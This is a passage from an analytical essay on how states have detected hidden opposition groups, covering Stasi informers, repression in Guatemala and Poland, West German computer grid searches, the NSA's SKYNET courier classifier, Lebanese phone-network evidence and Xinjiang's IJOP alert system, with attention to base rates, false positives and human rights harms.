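This evidence suggests that infiltration and attention to ordinary organizing did more to expose opposition groups than attempts to spot people who behaved as if they were hiding. But it concerns what the police relied on, and none of the studies includes a count of how the police first learned of each group, so they cannot establish that informers exposed most of them. The two methods also overlap. An informer may report a colleague for becoming secretive, and the Stasi used telephone taps and hidden microphones alongside its informers.

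#### Opponents who stopped hiding

Fear of informers led some opponents to act more openly. When the Polish dissident Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977, he did not know that it contained an opposition group. The group's members suspected him of working for the police, so they asked him to take part in a public hunger strike and accepted him once he agreed. The strike identified him to the police, but it also gave the group a reason to trust him, since an informer would presumably be less willing to take part.

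Student activists in the same city reasoned that the police would struggle to conspire against people who put their own names on notice boards. The secret police acknowledged in reports at the time that informers at the university had become less important and were denouncing fewer people. Thomas finds a similar approach among direct-action groups in New York City, which operate openly, follow transparent procedures and insist on nonviolence. This helps protect them from agents provocateurs and lets them keep recruiting under surveillance.

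Opposing the state openly makes detection much less useful, because the state learns little by finding people who have already announced themselves. But openness does not protect them from punishment, so it suits places where the state hesitates to arrest everyone who comes forward, and would have been useless in a ghetto under German rule.

### Whether finding organizers reduced dissent

The best archival evidence that detection can help rulers comes from Guatemala. *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations* (Sullivan, 2016) found that dissent declined significantly when state repression targeted the hidden work of building an organization, such as holding meetings, training participants and raising money. Dissent increased when repression targeted open challenges that were already under way.

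One explanation is that an organization is easiest to destroy while few people outside it know it exists. Repression at that stage removes people and resources the group needs, and few outsiders see it and become angry. Once a group can bring people into the streets, repression gives many more people a grievance. If this is right, a system that finds groups earlier could be valuable to a ruler even if it finds no more of them.

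The two categories are broader than "hidden organizing" and "open protest" suggest. Under Sullivan's coding rules, mobilization includes secret meetings, weapons purchases and membership of an insurgent organization, but also press conferences and graffiti, which are not hidden. Open challenges include marches and strikes, but also kidnappings, robberies and terrorism. The study therefore mainly compares building an organization with using it, which is close to comparing hidden with visible opposition but not the same.

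To compile the data, Sullivan first sampled an archive of about 10 million documents. More than 95% of the politically relevant documents in the sample were in the files of two offices, so his team read everything indexed under those offices, more than 300,000 documents in all. These records give far more detail than press reports or human rights investigations could, but they don't establish that repression reduced dissent, because the police may have acted against organizing in places where dissent was about to fall anyway.

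Sullivan tried to deal with this by using an instrumental variable, which affects dissent only by changing the amount of repression. He used the share of human rights abuses that human rights organizations had documented, because the government feared losing foreign aid and changed its behaviour when they reported on it. The results agreed with his main findings, but he describes several weaknesses in the method. Reports might encourage dissidents directly, and heavy repression could stop the organizations from working in an area. He also had to use the same measure to predict both kinds of repression, because the reports do not reliably distinguish between them.

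The Guatemalan state did not rely on careful targeting. Roughly 180,000 people died while the estimated number of armed guerrillas never exceeded 3,000, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Doctoral student researches violence in Guatemala*. That is about 60 deaths for every guerrilla at the movement's peak, which makes it hard to say how much of the state's success came from finding the right people. The ratio is not the state's error rate, because other guerrillas presumably replaced those who died, and soldiers killed whole villages without trying to identify fighters. Sullivan's results hold when he controls for indiscriminate repression, although the police files he used record few of the massacres.

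#### Protest and sabotage in Poland

A study of communist Poland initially seemed to show that secret police provoked the protests they were supposed to prevent. It covered 297 municipalities in Upper Silesia, of which 49 had at least one secret police officer at some point between 1945 and 1989. It compared officer numbers with 276 strikes by the Solidarity trade union between 1980 and 1986. Within a given municipality over time, each additional officer was associated with an increase in protest of 0.16 standard deviations.

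Because the police may have sent officers where they expected trouble, the researchers used the corrupted priests as an instrumental variable for surveillance. The Church decided where priests served, and the researchers argued that it had no reason to send corruptible ones to places that were more likely to protest decades later. This analysis also suggested that surveillance increased protest.

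In 2024 Hager and Krakowski published a correction to *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* because they had left the control variables out of one of the two stages of the calculation. With the controls included, the estimated effect of each additional officer on protest fell from 0.154 standard deviations to 0.038 and was no longer statistically significant. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.050, so it is compatible with a small decrease in protest or an increase almost as large as the original estimate. Hager and Krakowski point out that the analysis has few observations and that their other evidence still supports the link. But that evidence is mostly correlations and the recollections of dissidents, many of whom describe anger at being watched, so it is unclear whether more secret police caused more protest.

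The finding on sabotage survived the correction and became slightly stronger. "Sabotage" here means doing little or nothing during the unpaid Saturday work that the regime called voluntary. The researchers measured it by the value of the work done per person. Where there were more officers, people did more work, which means there was less sabotage. The researchers argue that opposition groups discouraged sabotage to avoid giving the regime an excuse for violence. However, the data cover 1975 to 1979, before Solidarity was founded in 1980, so the union's discipline cannot explain the result. Fear of getting caught is a simpler explanation, although the researchers found little sign of it in their interviews.

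#### Fewer prisoners and less trust in East Germany

Using data from East German counties for 1984 to 1988, Steinert found that counties with more informers for each person under an operative identity check had fewer political prisoners the following year. Counties with more informers per head of population also had fewer, and moving from a low to a high level was associated with about five fewer political imprisonments. Steinert predicted this pattern for a regime that tolerates no opposition, although a state that detects more opponents might be expected to imprison more of them.

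He also found that where the Stasi had more informers per head, it made more use of decomposition (*Zersetzung*), its term for secret harassment intended to break up groups and wear down individuals. Agents spread rumours about members, ruined careers, sent anonymous love letters to cause trouble between spouses, and moved or removed objects in people's homes to make them feel they were losing control. These tactics depended on inside knowledge, and victims could not easily prove that the state was responsible. This finding is weaker than the one on imprisonment because it loses statistical significance in some versions of the analysis.

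People may also have dissented less where there were more informers, which would explain the lower number of prisoners. Steinert thinks few East Germans knew whether their county had more informers than others, but informers could still have prevented dissent by breaking up groups early. The number of informers in each county also hardly changed over the period, so his comparison is mainly between counties, which can differ in ways he did not measure. In any case, a low number of political prisoners is poor evidence that a state cannot find its opponents.

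Informers also did damage that outlasted the regime. The Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how heavily to spy, although the rest of the East German state was highly centralized. People on either side of a district border therefore had similar lives but different numbers of informers around them, and Lichter and colleagues used this difference to study the effects of spying. They followed people in a household survey that began in East Germany in June 1990, and measured the density of informers in the county where each person had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

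An increase of one standard deviation in the density of Stasi informers, which is more than a third of the average density, lowered trust in strangers by about 0.1 standard deviations. It also lowered political interest, intention to vote, and monthly income, the last by 84 euros. The survey asked about trust in 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had gone. The final version of the study, which Lichter and colleagues published in 2021, reaches the same conclusion about trust.

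People who distrust strangers are probably harder to recruit into an opposition group, so informers may have hindered organizing even when they identified nobody. But the effect on trust is modest, it did not prevent the mass protests of 1989, and nobody measured how much it reduced opposition while the regime was in power.

### The opposition that police never saw

Because police archives cover only the opposition that the police noticed, they can give a false picture of how opponents behaved. Suppose a country has 100 opposition groups, half of them careful and half careless, and the police discover 10% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones. Their files will cover 5 careful groups and 40 careless ones. Careless groups will make up 89% of those in the files but only 50% of those in the country, so a historian who reads the files may conclude that opponents rarely tried to hide.

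The bias can also run the other way. If the police open files on people because they seem secretive, the archive will contain too many people who hid badly, which may make it look as if hiding usually fails. Without knowing why the police opened each file, a researcher can't tell which bias is larger.

How much opposition the police recorded also depended partly on how closely they looked for it. Lichter and colleagues note that around a third of the East Germans under constant monitoring lived in the district of Karl-Marx-Stadt, which had only 11% of the population. The district of Magdeburg had 8% of the population but 17% of the telephone conversations that the Stasi tapped. These differences may partly reflect where the opposition was, but they also reflect the choices of local offices. Thomson, in *Bureaucratic politics of authoritarian repression*, links changes in the surveillance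 capacity of Poland's secret police to a reorganization of its headquarters and to officers' interest in promotion.

Officers may also have misreported what they saw. Sullivan notes that Guatemalan police had an incentive to exaggerate a threat to get a larger budget, but also to play it down to look successful. The regime also wanted to conceal massacres from foreign governments. Because the surviving Stasi files have gaps, Steinert had to estimate the missing figures for some counties or leave those counties out.

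Comparing the files with a source the police did not produce can reduce the problem. Suppose police files mention 60 groups, former dissidents' memoirs mention 50, and 30 groups appear in both. The police then knew about 60% of the groups in the memoirs. If they knew about the same share of all groups, there were 100 in total. But conspicuous groups are more likely than quiet ones to appear in both sources, so the true total is probably higher. Sullivan and Davenport can make a similar check on what the police knew about one group, the RNA, using its own papers. No comparison can reveal a group that left no trace, and Finkel warns that an underground organization whose members all died is unlikely ever to become known.

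### Which adaptations would leave traces today

Police archives can't show what these groups would have revealed to a modern surveillance system, so what follows is inference. The RNA's move towards less visible activity would probably protect it less now. A Red Squad that stopped hearing about public events needed an informer to learn who was meeting in private. Today the location records of members' phones could show that the same people regularly gather in the same place. If they all left their phones behind, the gap in the records might be a sign of evasion, but its usefulness would depend on how rare such gaps are. The West German police faced the same question of rarity when they searched for hidden terrorists by computer in 1979.

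Targeted repression teaches survivors the skills for hiding that Finkel describes, but it also leaves the state with a list of the people it has punished. That list could help the state find organizers among people who evade surveillance. Suppose that 1 in 200 former detainees is an organizer, compared with 1 in 10,000 people nationwide. If evasion is 60 times as common among organizers as among others, a former detainee who evades surveillance has a 23% chance of being an organizer, versus 0.6% for evaders nationwide. The calculation assumes that former detainees behave like everyone else, which they may not. Many would have good reason to avoid surveillance even if they had given up politics, and the most skilled organizers would try not to do anything that stood out.

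Open opposition like Poland's would leave the most data, but better detection would affect it the least. The students in Katowice had already published their names, so software would have been little help in identifying members. The police could have used it to follow each student's contacts and find sympathizers who were not yet ready to put their names on the board.

Vetting new members protects a group from informers who try to join, but not from software that reads messages on an existing member's phone. A state with such software also has less need to persuade people to inform on their friends. Persuading them took the Stasi time and left it dependent on what they chose to report. A group of old friends who meet in person and keep no records would still be difficult to understand from data alone. A state might know that they met every week and still need an informer to learn whether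 they were planning a strike or just socializing.

After a raid, the RNA's members could connect it with the few people who had known about a meeting. That might be the hardest thing for another group to repeat. When a state combines phone records, camera footage and purchases, the people who escape arrest may not know which record led the police to the others. They would then learn less from each raid about how to avoid the next one, and might give up harmless habits while keeping the one that exposed them.

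## Computer searches for people who hide: Germany, Pakistan and Lebanon

In the 1970s West German police began using computers to look for people in hiding. Their main target was the Red Army Faction (RAF), a left-wing group that carried out bombings, kidnappings and murders. Horst Herold, who ran the Federal Criminal Police Office from 1971 to 1981, developed a method of searching for people missing from ordinary records.

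### Search by elimination in Frankfurt

German police call a computer search through other organizations' records a *Rasterfahndung*, or grid search. *Kommissar Computer* (Hartung, 2010) draws on Herold's writings to explain its two forms. In a positive search, the police have a partial description of an unknown offender and look for people who match it. In a negative search, or search by elimination, they have no description, so they start with a large set of people and delete everyone unlikely to be the offender until only a few are left.

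RAF members were hard to describe because they blended in. They drove the same fast BMWs as other people and rented flats in new high-rise blocks where nobody knew the neighbours. But someone has to pay the electricity bill even for a hidden flat. A search for such flats works roughly as follows:

1. The police obtain a list on which the people they want are likely to appear, such as the customers of an electricity company.
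2. They delete customers who pay by direct debit, on the assumption that someone living under a false name pays in cash.
3. They delete everyone whose name is in the official register of residents. Residents of Germany have to register their address, so most real people are in it and most invented ones are not.
4. They delete people who appear in other records that the offender would not be in. Herold's example was that if the police know the offender isn't a pensioner, the pension insurer can remove all pensioners.
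5. Detectives investigate whoever is left.

Each step treats a missing record as a sign that someone may be hiding, and several weak signs can add up to a strong one. Suppose that 20,000 customers pay in cash and that five of them are hiding from the police. If the register of residents contains 98% of the others, removing those people leaves about 400 innocent customers. If two more sets of records each remove 90% of the innocent people still on the list, four remain alongside the five in hiding.

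The list shrinks much less if the same innocent people are missing from several records, for instance because they have just arrived in the city. If the last two sets of records each remove only half of the remaining innocent people, 100 of them are left, and fewer than one in 20 people on the final list is in hiding.

According to the journalist Dorothea Hauser, quoted in Pankow's *Der negative Rasterfahnder* (2014), the police used the method only once under Herold. In February 1979 they searched the whole Frankfurt area and were left with two people, a wanted drug dealer and the RAF member Rolf Heißler.

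This case strongly supports the claim that evasion gives people away. Both people left on the final list were hiding from the police, and their precautions seem to have singled them out. The drug dealer also illustrates that the method finds people who hide, whatever their reason. In a country where many people hide from creditors, violent relatives or the immigration authorities, the list would be longer and a smaller share of the people on it would belong to the group.

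West Germany had released Heißler from prison in 1975, with several other militants, in exchange for a kidnapped politician, so the police already knew his name and that he belonged to the RAF. They lacked his address and the name he was using. Discovering that someone belongs to an opposition group is harder than finding a known member.

Nobody knows how many other members the search missed. If the RAF also had a flat in the name of a registered supporter, the computer would have deleted it along with the innocent households. The account of the result comes from Hauser's admiring article on Herold's 80th birthday, but Pankow, who is hostile to Herold, repeats the result without disputing it.

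Andreas Baader, one of the RAF's leaders, made Herold's publications required reading for members. Volker Speitel, a former member, wrote in 1980 that computerized searches threatened the group more by making the police less visible than through their practical successes. He argued that the police made more mistakes without computers, and that acting against the wrong people caused much wider outrage. This is only one man's opinion, but it fits Xu's argument about the drawbacks of indiscriminate repression.

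Herold argued that search by elimination protected privacy because other agencies' records would only be used to remove names from the starting list, so the police would never possess those records. But Hartung points out that the police still hold the starting list, and everyone on it begins as a suspect. Pankow objects that the method uses an investigation to separate suspects from innocent people, when that separation should be a precondition for investigating.

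### The search for sleepers after September 2001

German police tried a related method after the attacks of 11 September 2001, some of whose perpetrators had lived in Germany, to find "sleepers", terrorists who live ordinary lives until they are ready to act. They used a positive search, with a profile of Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from a country with a mostly Muslim population.

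The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) reports that universities, residents' registration offices and the national register of foreigners gave about 5.2 million records to police in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous German state. A computer search found 11,004 matches, and the police deleted the other records.

Police forces across Germany sent about 32,000 matching records to the Federal Criminal Police Office. The office compared them with other data, such as lists of people who held pilot's licences or needed security clearance under the Atomic Energy Act. By the time of the ruling, the search had not identified any sleepers, and prosecutors had not charged anyone using evidence from it.

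The court's explanation of how this search differed also helps explain why it failed. Sleepers were assumed to behave like everyone else, so the police had no suspicious behaviour to look for and had to rely on broad characteristics such as religion and age. The judges contrasted this with a search for offenders who behave unusually, which is the kind the police ran in Frankfurt. In the search for sleepers, inconspicuous behaviour itself became a criterion, although nearly everyone in Germany met it.

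The profile narrowed the search to about one record in 476 in North Rhine-Westphalia. If every sleeper fitted it, a person who matched was 476 times as likely to be a sleeper as a random person in the data. In the earlier example of organizers who evade surveillance, evasion raised the probability by a factor of only about 60. But sleepers were so rare, if there were any, that a person who matched was still unlikely to be one. If ten had been living in the state and all fitted the profile, only one in 1,100 matches would have been a sleeper.

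There may also have been no sleepers to find, so the result doesn't establish how many the search would miss. It shows that the police could investigate tens of thousands of people selected by a computer and still not know whether the group they were looking for existed.

A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the order to hand over the data. The court ruled that the order violated his right to decide how others use his personal information. It upheld the state law that allowed such searches, but limited them to cases of specific danger to something as important as people's lives or the security of the state. A general threat of terrorism, such as the one since September 2001, was not enough.

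The court objected to the burden the search placed on people who had done nothing to prompt it, not to its low yield. The judges wrote that a method can be suitable even if it affects many people and produces useful intelligence in comparatively few cases. But those who matched the profile were more likely to become targets of further investigation, and a search aimed at Muslim foreigners risked stigmatizing them. Most of those affected would never have received individual notice. The student could sue only because the order had become public, which the law did not require.

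### Thirty-one searches in criminal cases

Most accounts of grid searches concern famous cases, which are a poor guide to how well the method usually works. *Die Implementation der Rasterfahndung*, a study by the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law, is more representative. The researchers tried to find every German criminal investigation that had used a grid search since parliament added the method to the code of criminal procedure in 1992. They identified 30 and obtained the files of 27, which contained 31 searches. They also interviewed 24 experts from law enforcement.

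Of the 31 searches, 22 produced new leads, but only four led to the capture of an offender. The investigators judged the searches even more harshly than the researchers did. Of the 14 searches for which the files recorded the investigators' verdict, they considered eight unsuccessful.

In three of the four successes, the police already had the offender's DNA and used the grid search to decide whom to ask for a sample. The search did not need to be precise, because the DNA test could clear anyone innocent. The median search produced 85 matches, few enough to test or interview, although a few very long lists raised the average to 2,357.

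A state looking for organized opposition rarely has a test as reliable as DNA matching. Membership of a group leaves no physical trace to compare with a sample, so the police have to follow people, question them or rely on informers. These methods are slow and also produce errors.

The parliament had intended grid searches partly to uncover the structure of organized crime. In 15 years the police used them in only two investigations of organized crime, and in neither to map a criminal organization. Most of the cases involved murders, sexual offences or other serious violence. This record offers little evidence that the method can find groups, mainly because the police did not try to use it that way.

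Part of the reason may be the work involved. Comparing the data usually took a day, but the records came in incompatible formats, and in one case converting them took 554 working days. Another conversion destroyed all of the data. Modern software greatly reduces this work, so the scarcity of such searches between 1992 and 2007 is weak evidence of how common they could be now. Checking every match is harder to automate.

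### SKYNET and the couriers of Pakistan

Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders avoided telephones and sent messages by courier. The couriers had phones, however, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to identify the couriers by how their phones moved and were used. *SKYNET*, a set of NSA slides from June 2012, describes the attempt.

The agency had metadata on about 55 million phones that had been in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. It also had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards that it attributed to known couriers. Its analysts described each phone by 80 features, including how many different cell towers it had used, since the couriers travelled more than most people. The analysts wanted to find strangers who behaved like the couriers, so they did not use records of whom the couriers had called.

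To test this, the analysts held back one of the seven pairs, trained a classifier on the other six, and checked how highly it ranked the missing one. They repeated this for each pair. For comparison, they used 100,000 phones picked at random and assumed none belonged to a courier.

Their first method averaged the data on the known couriers' phones and looked for other phones close to that average. It worked badly, flagging 20% of ordinary phones in order to catch half of the couriers. Random guessing would have flagged 50%. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees that each sort phones by a series of simple tests. This flagged only 0.18% of ordinary phones, but still missed half of the couriers.

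The analysts then added more phone numbers to the training data. They took these from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and kept the ones whose travel patterns they considered interesting. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

#### How many of the flagged phones would be couriers'

Among 55 million phones, even a false alarm rate of 0.18% would produce about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400. The precision, or the share of flagged phones that belonged to couriers, depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew. The table gives the precision for three assumed numbers of couriers, with one phone each.

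| Assumed number of couriers | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% false alarms | Precision at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

If there were 1,000 couriers, the first classifier would give the agency a list on which one phone in 200 belonged to a courier. The additional training data removed more than 95% of the false alarms, but only one phone in ten on the second classifier's list would belong to a courier. Such a list is a poor basis for killing or arresting someone, but it may be a good one for deciding whose calls to listen to.

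The error rates are uncertain. The false alarm rate of 0.008% represents eight phones out of 100,000. Allowing for chance, the true rate could produce anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms among 55 million phones. The miss rate is even less certain because it is based on seven couriers. If those seven worked for the same leaders and travelled the same routes, the classifier might miss far more than half of the couriers who worked elsewhere.

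Another of the agency's measures also shows how little seven examples can establish. The analysts divided one by each courier's rank and averaged the results. This average is close to 1 if the couriers are near the top of the list and close to 0 if they are far down it. The first random forest scored about 1/10. Ranking one courier second and another fifth would have been enough for that score, even if the other five couriers were thousands of places lower. With the additional training data, the score fell slightly, to 1/14, although the false alarm rate had improved greatly.

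When the analysts ran the better classifier on all 55 million phones, the NSA was already targeting 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones for surveillance. A random selection of 500 would have contained fewer than one such phone. The analysts found this encouraging. It is some evidence that the classifier picked out people who interested the agency, but those people were not necessarily couriers. The agency had also chosen many of the training examples from its own intelligence reports, so the classifier may have partly learned whom the agency already suspected.

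#### The journalist

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and list his employer. Zaidan has denied belonging to either group.

A reporter who covers militants travels to many of the same places as their couriers, sometimes to meet the same people, so his phone metadata may look very similar to theirs. More data of the same kind would not necessarily separate them, because the classifier had correctly recognized how he travelled. The mistake would be in what an analyst concluded from his travel. A state looking for organizers would have the same problem with lawyers, aid workers and relatives of opposition members.

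#### Where evasion came in

None of these error rates measures how accurately evasion alone identifies people. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), an earlier set of NSA slides that uses travel data from November 2011, lists other signs the agency looked for, including frequently switching a phone off, frequently changing the handset or SIM card, and using a phone very little or only for incoming calls. The machine learning models for finding couriers were a separate item on that list. Some of the 80 features may have captured similar behaviour, but the agency reported no error rate for any of this behaviour.

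The earlier slides suggest that analysts first looked for phones that had made suspicious journeys, for example between Peshawar and Lahore. They then seem to have checked which of those travellers also switched off or swapped their phones unusually often, or were one or two contacts away from a known suspect. Evasive habits are stronger evidence in a group that is already suspicious, but many of these travellers would have innocent reasons for them. Someone who only receives calls may be saving money, and a phone may often lose its connection because its owner can't charge it.

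#### Whether the scores led to killings

The United States was carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan at the time, and in 2016 the technology site Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might have caused the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Its report relied on a data scientist who considered the NSA's use of the algorithm absurdly optimistic. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but the NSA had too few training examples, the examples were unrepresentative, and its validation was inadequate.

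These criticisms concern the quality of the classifier and don't establish what the agency did with the scores. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told the magazine that such a system was more likely to advise analysts than to make decisions, and that he expected, or at least hoped, that people had the final say. The earlier slides also include a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritizes the travel reports, and the results in the 2012 slides are labeled preliminary.

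It is therefore unknown whether anyone died because of a SKYNET score. Review by a human analyst is only a partial safeguard. If nine of every ten names on a list are wrong, the analyst must reject almost everyone the system flags, often with little information beyond the metadata that made them look suspicious.

### Closed phone networks in Lebanon

Investigators in Lebanon had an advantage over the NSA because they were looking for the people behind an attack that had already happened. On 14 February 2005 a bomb in Beirut killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri and 21 other people. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, the international court that tried the case, relied heavily on phone records in its 2020 judgment.

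The most important records came from eight phones that investigators called the red network. The users started calling one another in early January 2005 and called almost nobody else. Some of the phones were near Hariri on days when the attackers were apparently watching him. The users made their last call on the network about two minutes before the explosion.

Because the users kept these phones separate from their ordinary lives, nobody could identify them through their friends and families. But this also made the phones unusual, since they were not used to call the normal range of people, such as shops and relatives, and were abandoned on the day of the attack. Once investigators knew when and where the attack had taken place, they could find a group of phones whose activity matched it.

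Investigators still had to work out who had carried the phones. They looked for personal phones that had repeatedly been in the same places at the same times as phones in the network, which suggested that one person was carrying both. The trial judges accepted this evidence against one defendant, Salim Ayyash, and convicted him. They acquitted the three others, but appeals judges convicted two of them in 2022. The judges thus disagreed about what largely the same records proved against particular people. The court tried all four men in their absence, so the convictions did not put anyone in prison.

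The case is strong evidence that a closed phone network can expose a group after it acts, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have found the group beforehand. In January 2005 investigators would have had to search all of Lebanon's call records for small groups of phones that mainly contacted one another, without knowing which journeys or dates mattered. Some families, delivery firms and building crews presumably had similar calling patterns. Nobody has published a count of such groups, so the precision of an advance search is unknown.

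### What the searchers needed to know beforehand

When they began, the police in Frankfurt knew that RAF members were living in rented flats under false names, and investigators in Beirut knew the time and place of the attack. They therefore knew which kind of hiding to look for and could ignore most people who hid for other reasons. The police who searched for sleepers had hardly any such knowledge, and the NSA had to derive it from seven examples.

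A state therefore seems to need another source of information about a group, often an informer, a captured member or an earlier attack, before it can make much use of the group's attempts to hide. Computer searches thus add to the methods of the old secret police more than they replace them. A group the state has never heard of is considerably safer, although a system that could find unfamiliar patterns without instructions on what to look for might change this.

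All four cases concern small, violent groups whose situation required much of the concealment that exposed them. Heißler needed a false name because he was already wanted, and the red network needed separate phones because its users were planning a murder. Most organizers of a strike or a protest movement live at their registered address and pay their bills in the usual way, so a search like the one in Frankfurt would remove them at an early step. In this they resemble the supposed sleepers, but unlike a sleeper waiting alone, they have to keep in touch with one another and recruit, so their contacts are likely to reveal more than their household records.

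Elimination also works better as ordinary records become more complete. In the example of the 20,000 electricity customers, the register of residents missed 2% of innocent people and left 400 of them under suspicion. A register that missed 0.2% would leave 40. Phones, bank cards and online accounts now produce records about nearly everyone in many countries, so fewer people lack them by accident and a missing record is more suspicious. Elimination would work better for this reason even if people in hiding behaved as they did in 1979 and the software never improved.

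## Flagging whole populations for avoiding surveillance: Xinjiang, Turkey and the courts

The police in Frankfurt searched one city once, for a group they already knew about. Two governments have since treated signs of hiding as grounds for suspicion across whole populations. In Xinjiang, a computer system alerts officials whenever people drop out of its records. In Turkey, courts convicted thousands of people of belonging to a terrorist organization because they had used an encrypted messaging app.

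A government can treat signs that someone is avoiding surveillance as a lead and send someone to find out why, treat them as proof that the person belongs to the group it is looking for, or make avoidance an offence and punish people for it whatever their reasons. An innocent person may only get a police visit if the behaviour is treated as a lead, but he may go to prison if a court accepts it as proof.

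### How the system in Xinjiang works

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is one of the main systems the Chinese authorities use to watch people in Xinjiang, where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, examines the phone app through which officials communicate with the platform. The organization obtained a copy of the app and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineer it. They had no password and could not log in, so they learned what instructions officials receive through the app but not how the central system analyses its data.

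The system collects data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and the entrances of housing estates and schools. It also draws on records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and visits to petrol stations, where drivers have to swipe their identity cards. Officials add details, including height, blood type and political affiliation, when they visit people at home or stop them in the street. All of this goes into a file under the person's national identity number.

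Most alerts appear to come from simple rules, which are much cruder than the prediction the authorities have advertised. For example, if the person who buys petrol for a car is not its registered owner, the system notifies a local official and supplies the details it has. The official questions the people involved, picks an explanation from a menu, and records whether they seem suspicious and whether the police should investigate.

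Many of the rules concern people who have become harder to watch. The system sends an alert when it loses track of a phone, identity card or vehicle, which it labels "off-grid", or when someone uses one that belongs to another person. Officials also check whether people use any of 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, Telegram and various VPNs, or "unusual" software that few people have. Habitually avoiding one's own front door also counts as suspicious.

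Looking for rare software makes some sense, but if a program is rare because it is old or foreign, organizers may be no more likely to have it than anyone else.

The menus show that the designers expected many innocent explanations. An identity card may have disappeared from the records because its owner is away for work or study, on a tour or in hospital. The menu also lists criminal detention and "political education", so a card could apparently disappear because the state had detained its owner.

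The app lists 36 types of person who need special attention. Officials also have to investigate the relatives of people who can't be contacted, use a phone registered to someone else, or have merely opened a new phone account. This is very different from checking the contacts of a known organizer. A person with a new phone number is probably not an organizer, so his relatives are hardly more likely than anyone else to be organizers.

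Surveillance can also cause the behaviour that officials are looking for. One woman told Human Rights Watch that an official had phoned her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had had her number. The mother was frightened and accidentally cut off the call. She then got a new SIM card using her son's identity card, and two days later the authorities detained them both for buying it and using it to call the daughter. Fear of the police had led the mother to use a number registered to someone else, which is the kind of mismatch that sets off an alert.

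### One week of alerts

The China Cables, a set of leaked government documents, contain figures on what happened after the alerts. Linguists and other experts verified the documents, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). One document, the Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

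In that week the system notified local governments of 24,412 suspicious people. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and detained 706 as criminal suspects. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were temporarily unable to detain 5,508. About two thirds of the people the system flagged ended up in some form of detention.

| Prefecture | People flagged | Detained as criminal suspects | Sent to "education and training" |
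|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | None listed | 11,165 (68%) |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 542 (17%) | 2,475 (75%) |
| Kezhou | 2,596 | 85 (3%) | 737 (28%) |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 79 (3%) | 1,306 (55%) |

The numbers of people flagged in each prefecture add up to 200 more than the stated total, so at least one figure in the English translation must be wrong.

The police detained 706 of the flagged people, or 3%, as criminal suspects. This is the closest thing to an official estimate of how many were dangerous, but it is a poor measure of precision because someone detained as a criminal suspect may never have organized anything. The share also ranged from zero in Kashgar to 17% in Hotan. Opponents may have been more common in Hotan, but a difference this large probably also reflects how local officials applied their instructions.

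Officials reported that some of the people were hard to check because they had moved away, had phones or documents in other people's names, or had died while others went on using their papers. The committee called such cases "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue them, apparently even where the person had died or did not exist, rather than concluding that its records were unreliable. A missing record was informative in Frankfurt because the register of residents was nearly complete, but the authorities in Xinjiang treated gaps as signs of hiding without knowing how many were errors.

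Four days earlier, in *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), the committee had circulated a narrower set of clues under the heading "disconnect". At least 4,122 people had each used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times since September 2015. Local officials were to review them one by one and report any detentions within three days.

If all 4,122 belonged to Xinjiang's Turkic Muslim population, about one person in 3,000 had done this. That is rare enough to be a strong signal if organizers do it much more often than other people. But the list presumably also included people who kept switching to cheaper phone contracts, and the committee sent out the list before anyone had checked how many of the 4,122 were involved in terrorism.

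### The reasons for detention

The Aksu List, a leaked document from late 2018 covering more than 2,000 detainees, gives officials' reasons for each detention. Human Rights Watch found that officials cited "terrorism" or "extremism" in only about 10% of cases, and did not accuse even these detainees of committing, supporting or plotting violence. Around four fifths of these detainees were listed because they were related to someone else, such as a person who had shared "extremist" recordings.

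People on the list had switched off their phones, gone missing for a while, lacked a fixed address, or used a phone number or identity card in another name. One had lost an identity card that someone else then used. Officials sent one man to a camp because they could not eliminate their suspicion of him. But the system had flagged most people for their relationships, communications or travelling companions, so contacts seem to have exposed more people to detention than hiding did.

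The Chinese government says its measures in Xinjiang target separatism, terrorism and extremism. The region had seen several violent incidents, including the bombing of a market in Urumqi in 2014, and in a white paper of March 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014. In a reply to the China Cables quoted by ICIJ, officials said that Xinjiang had become much safer and denied that any documents ordering "detention camps" existed. Less violence would not show that the system picked out the right people, however, since detaining so many people might reduce violence even if the authorities chose them at random.

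In mid-2019 an official who worked with the system told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues at first arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, sent money to a militant group or taken part in riots. He said that once they had quotas to meet, they began to detain drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with their neighbours, and to accuse them of extremism.

Later they rarely marked anyone as suspicious, because they had too many alerts to check. If the system had lost track of a villager, they went to his home and asked whether he had been working in the fields and had not gone anywhere. If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine.

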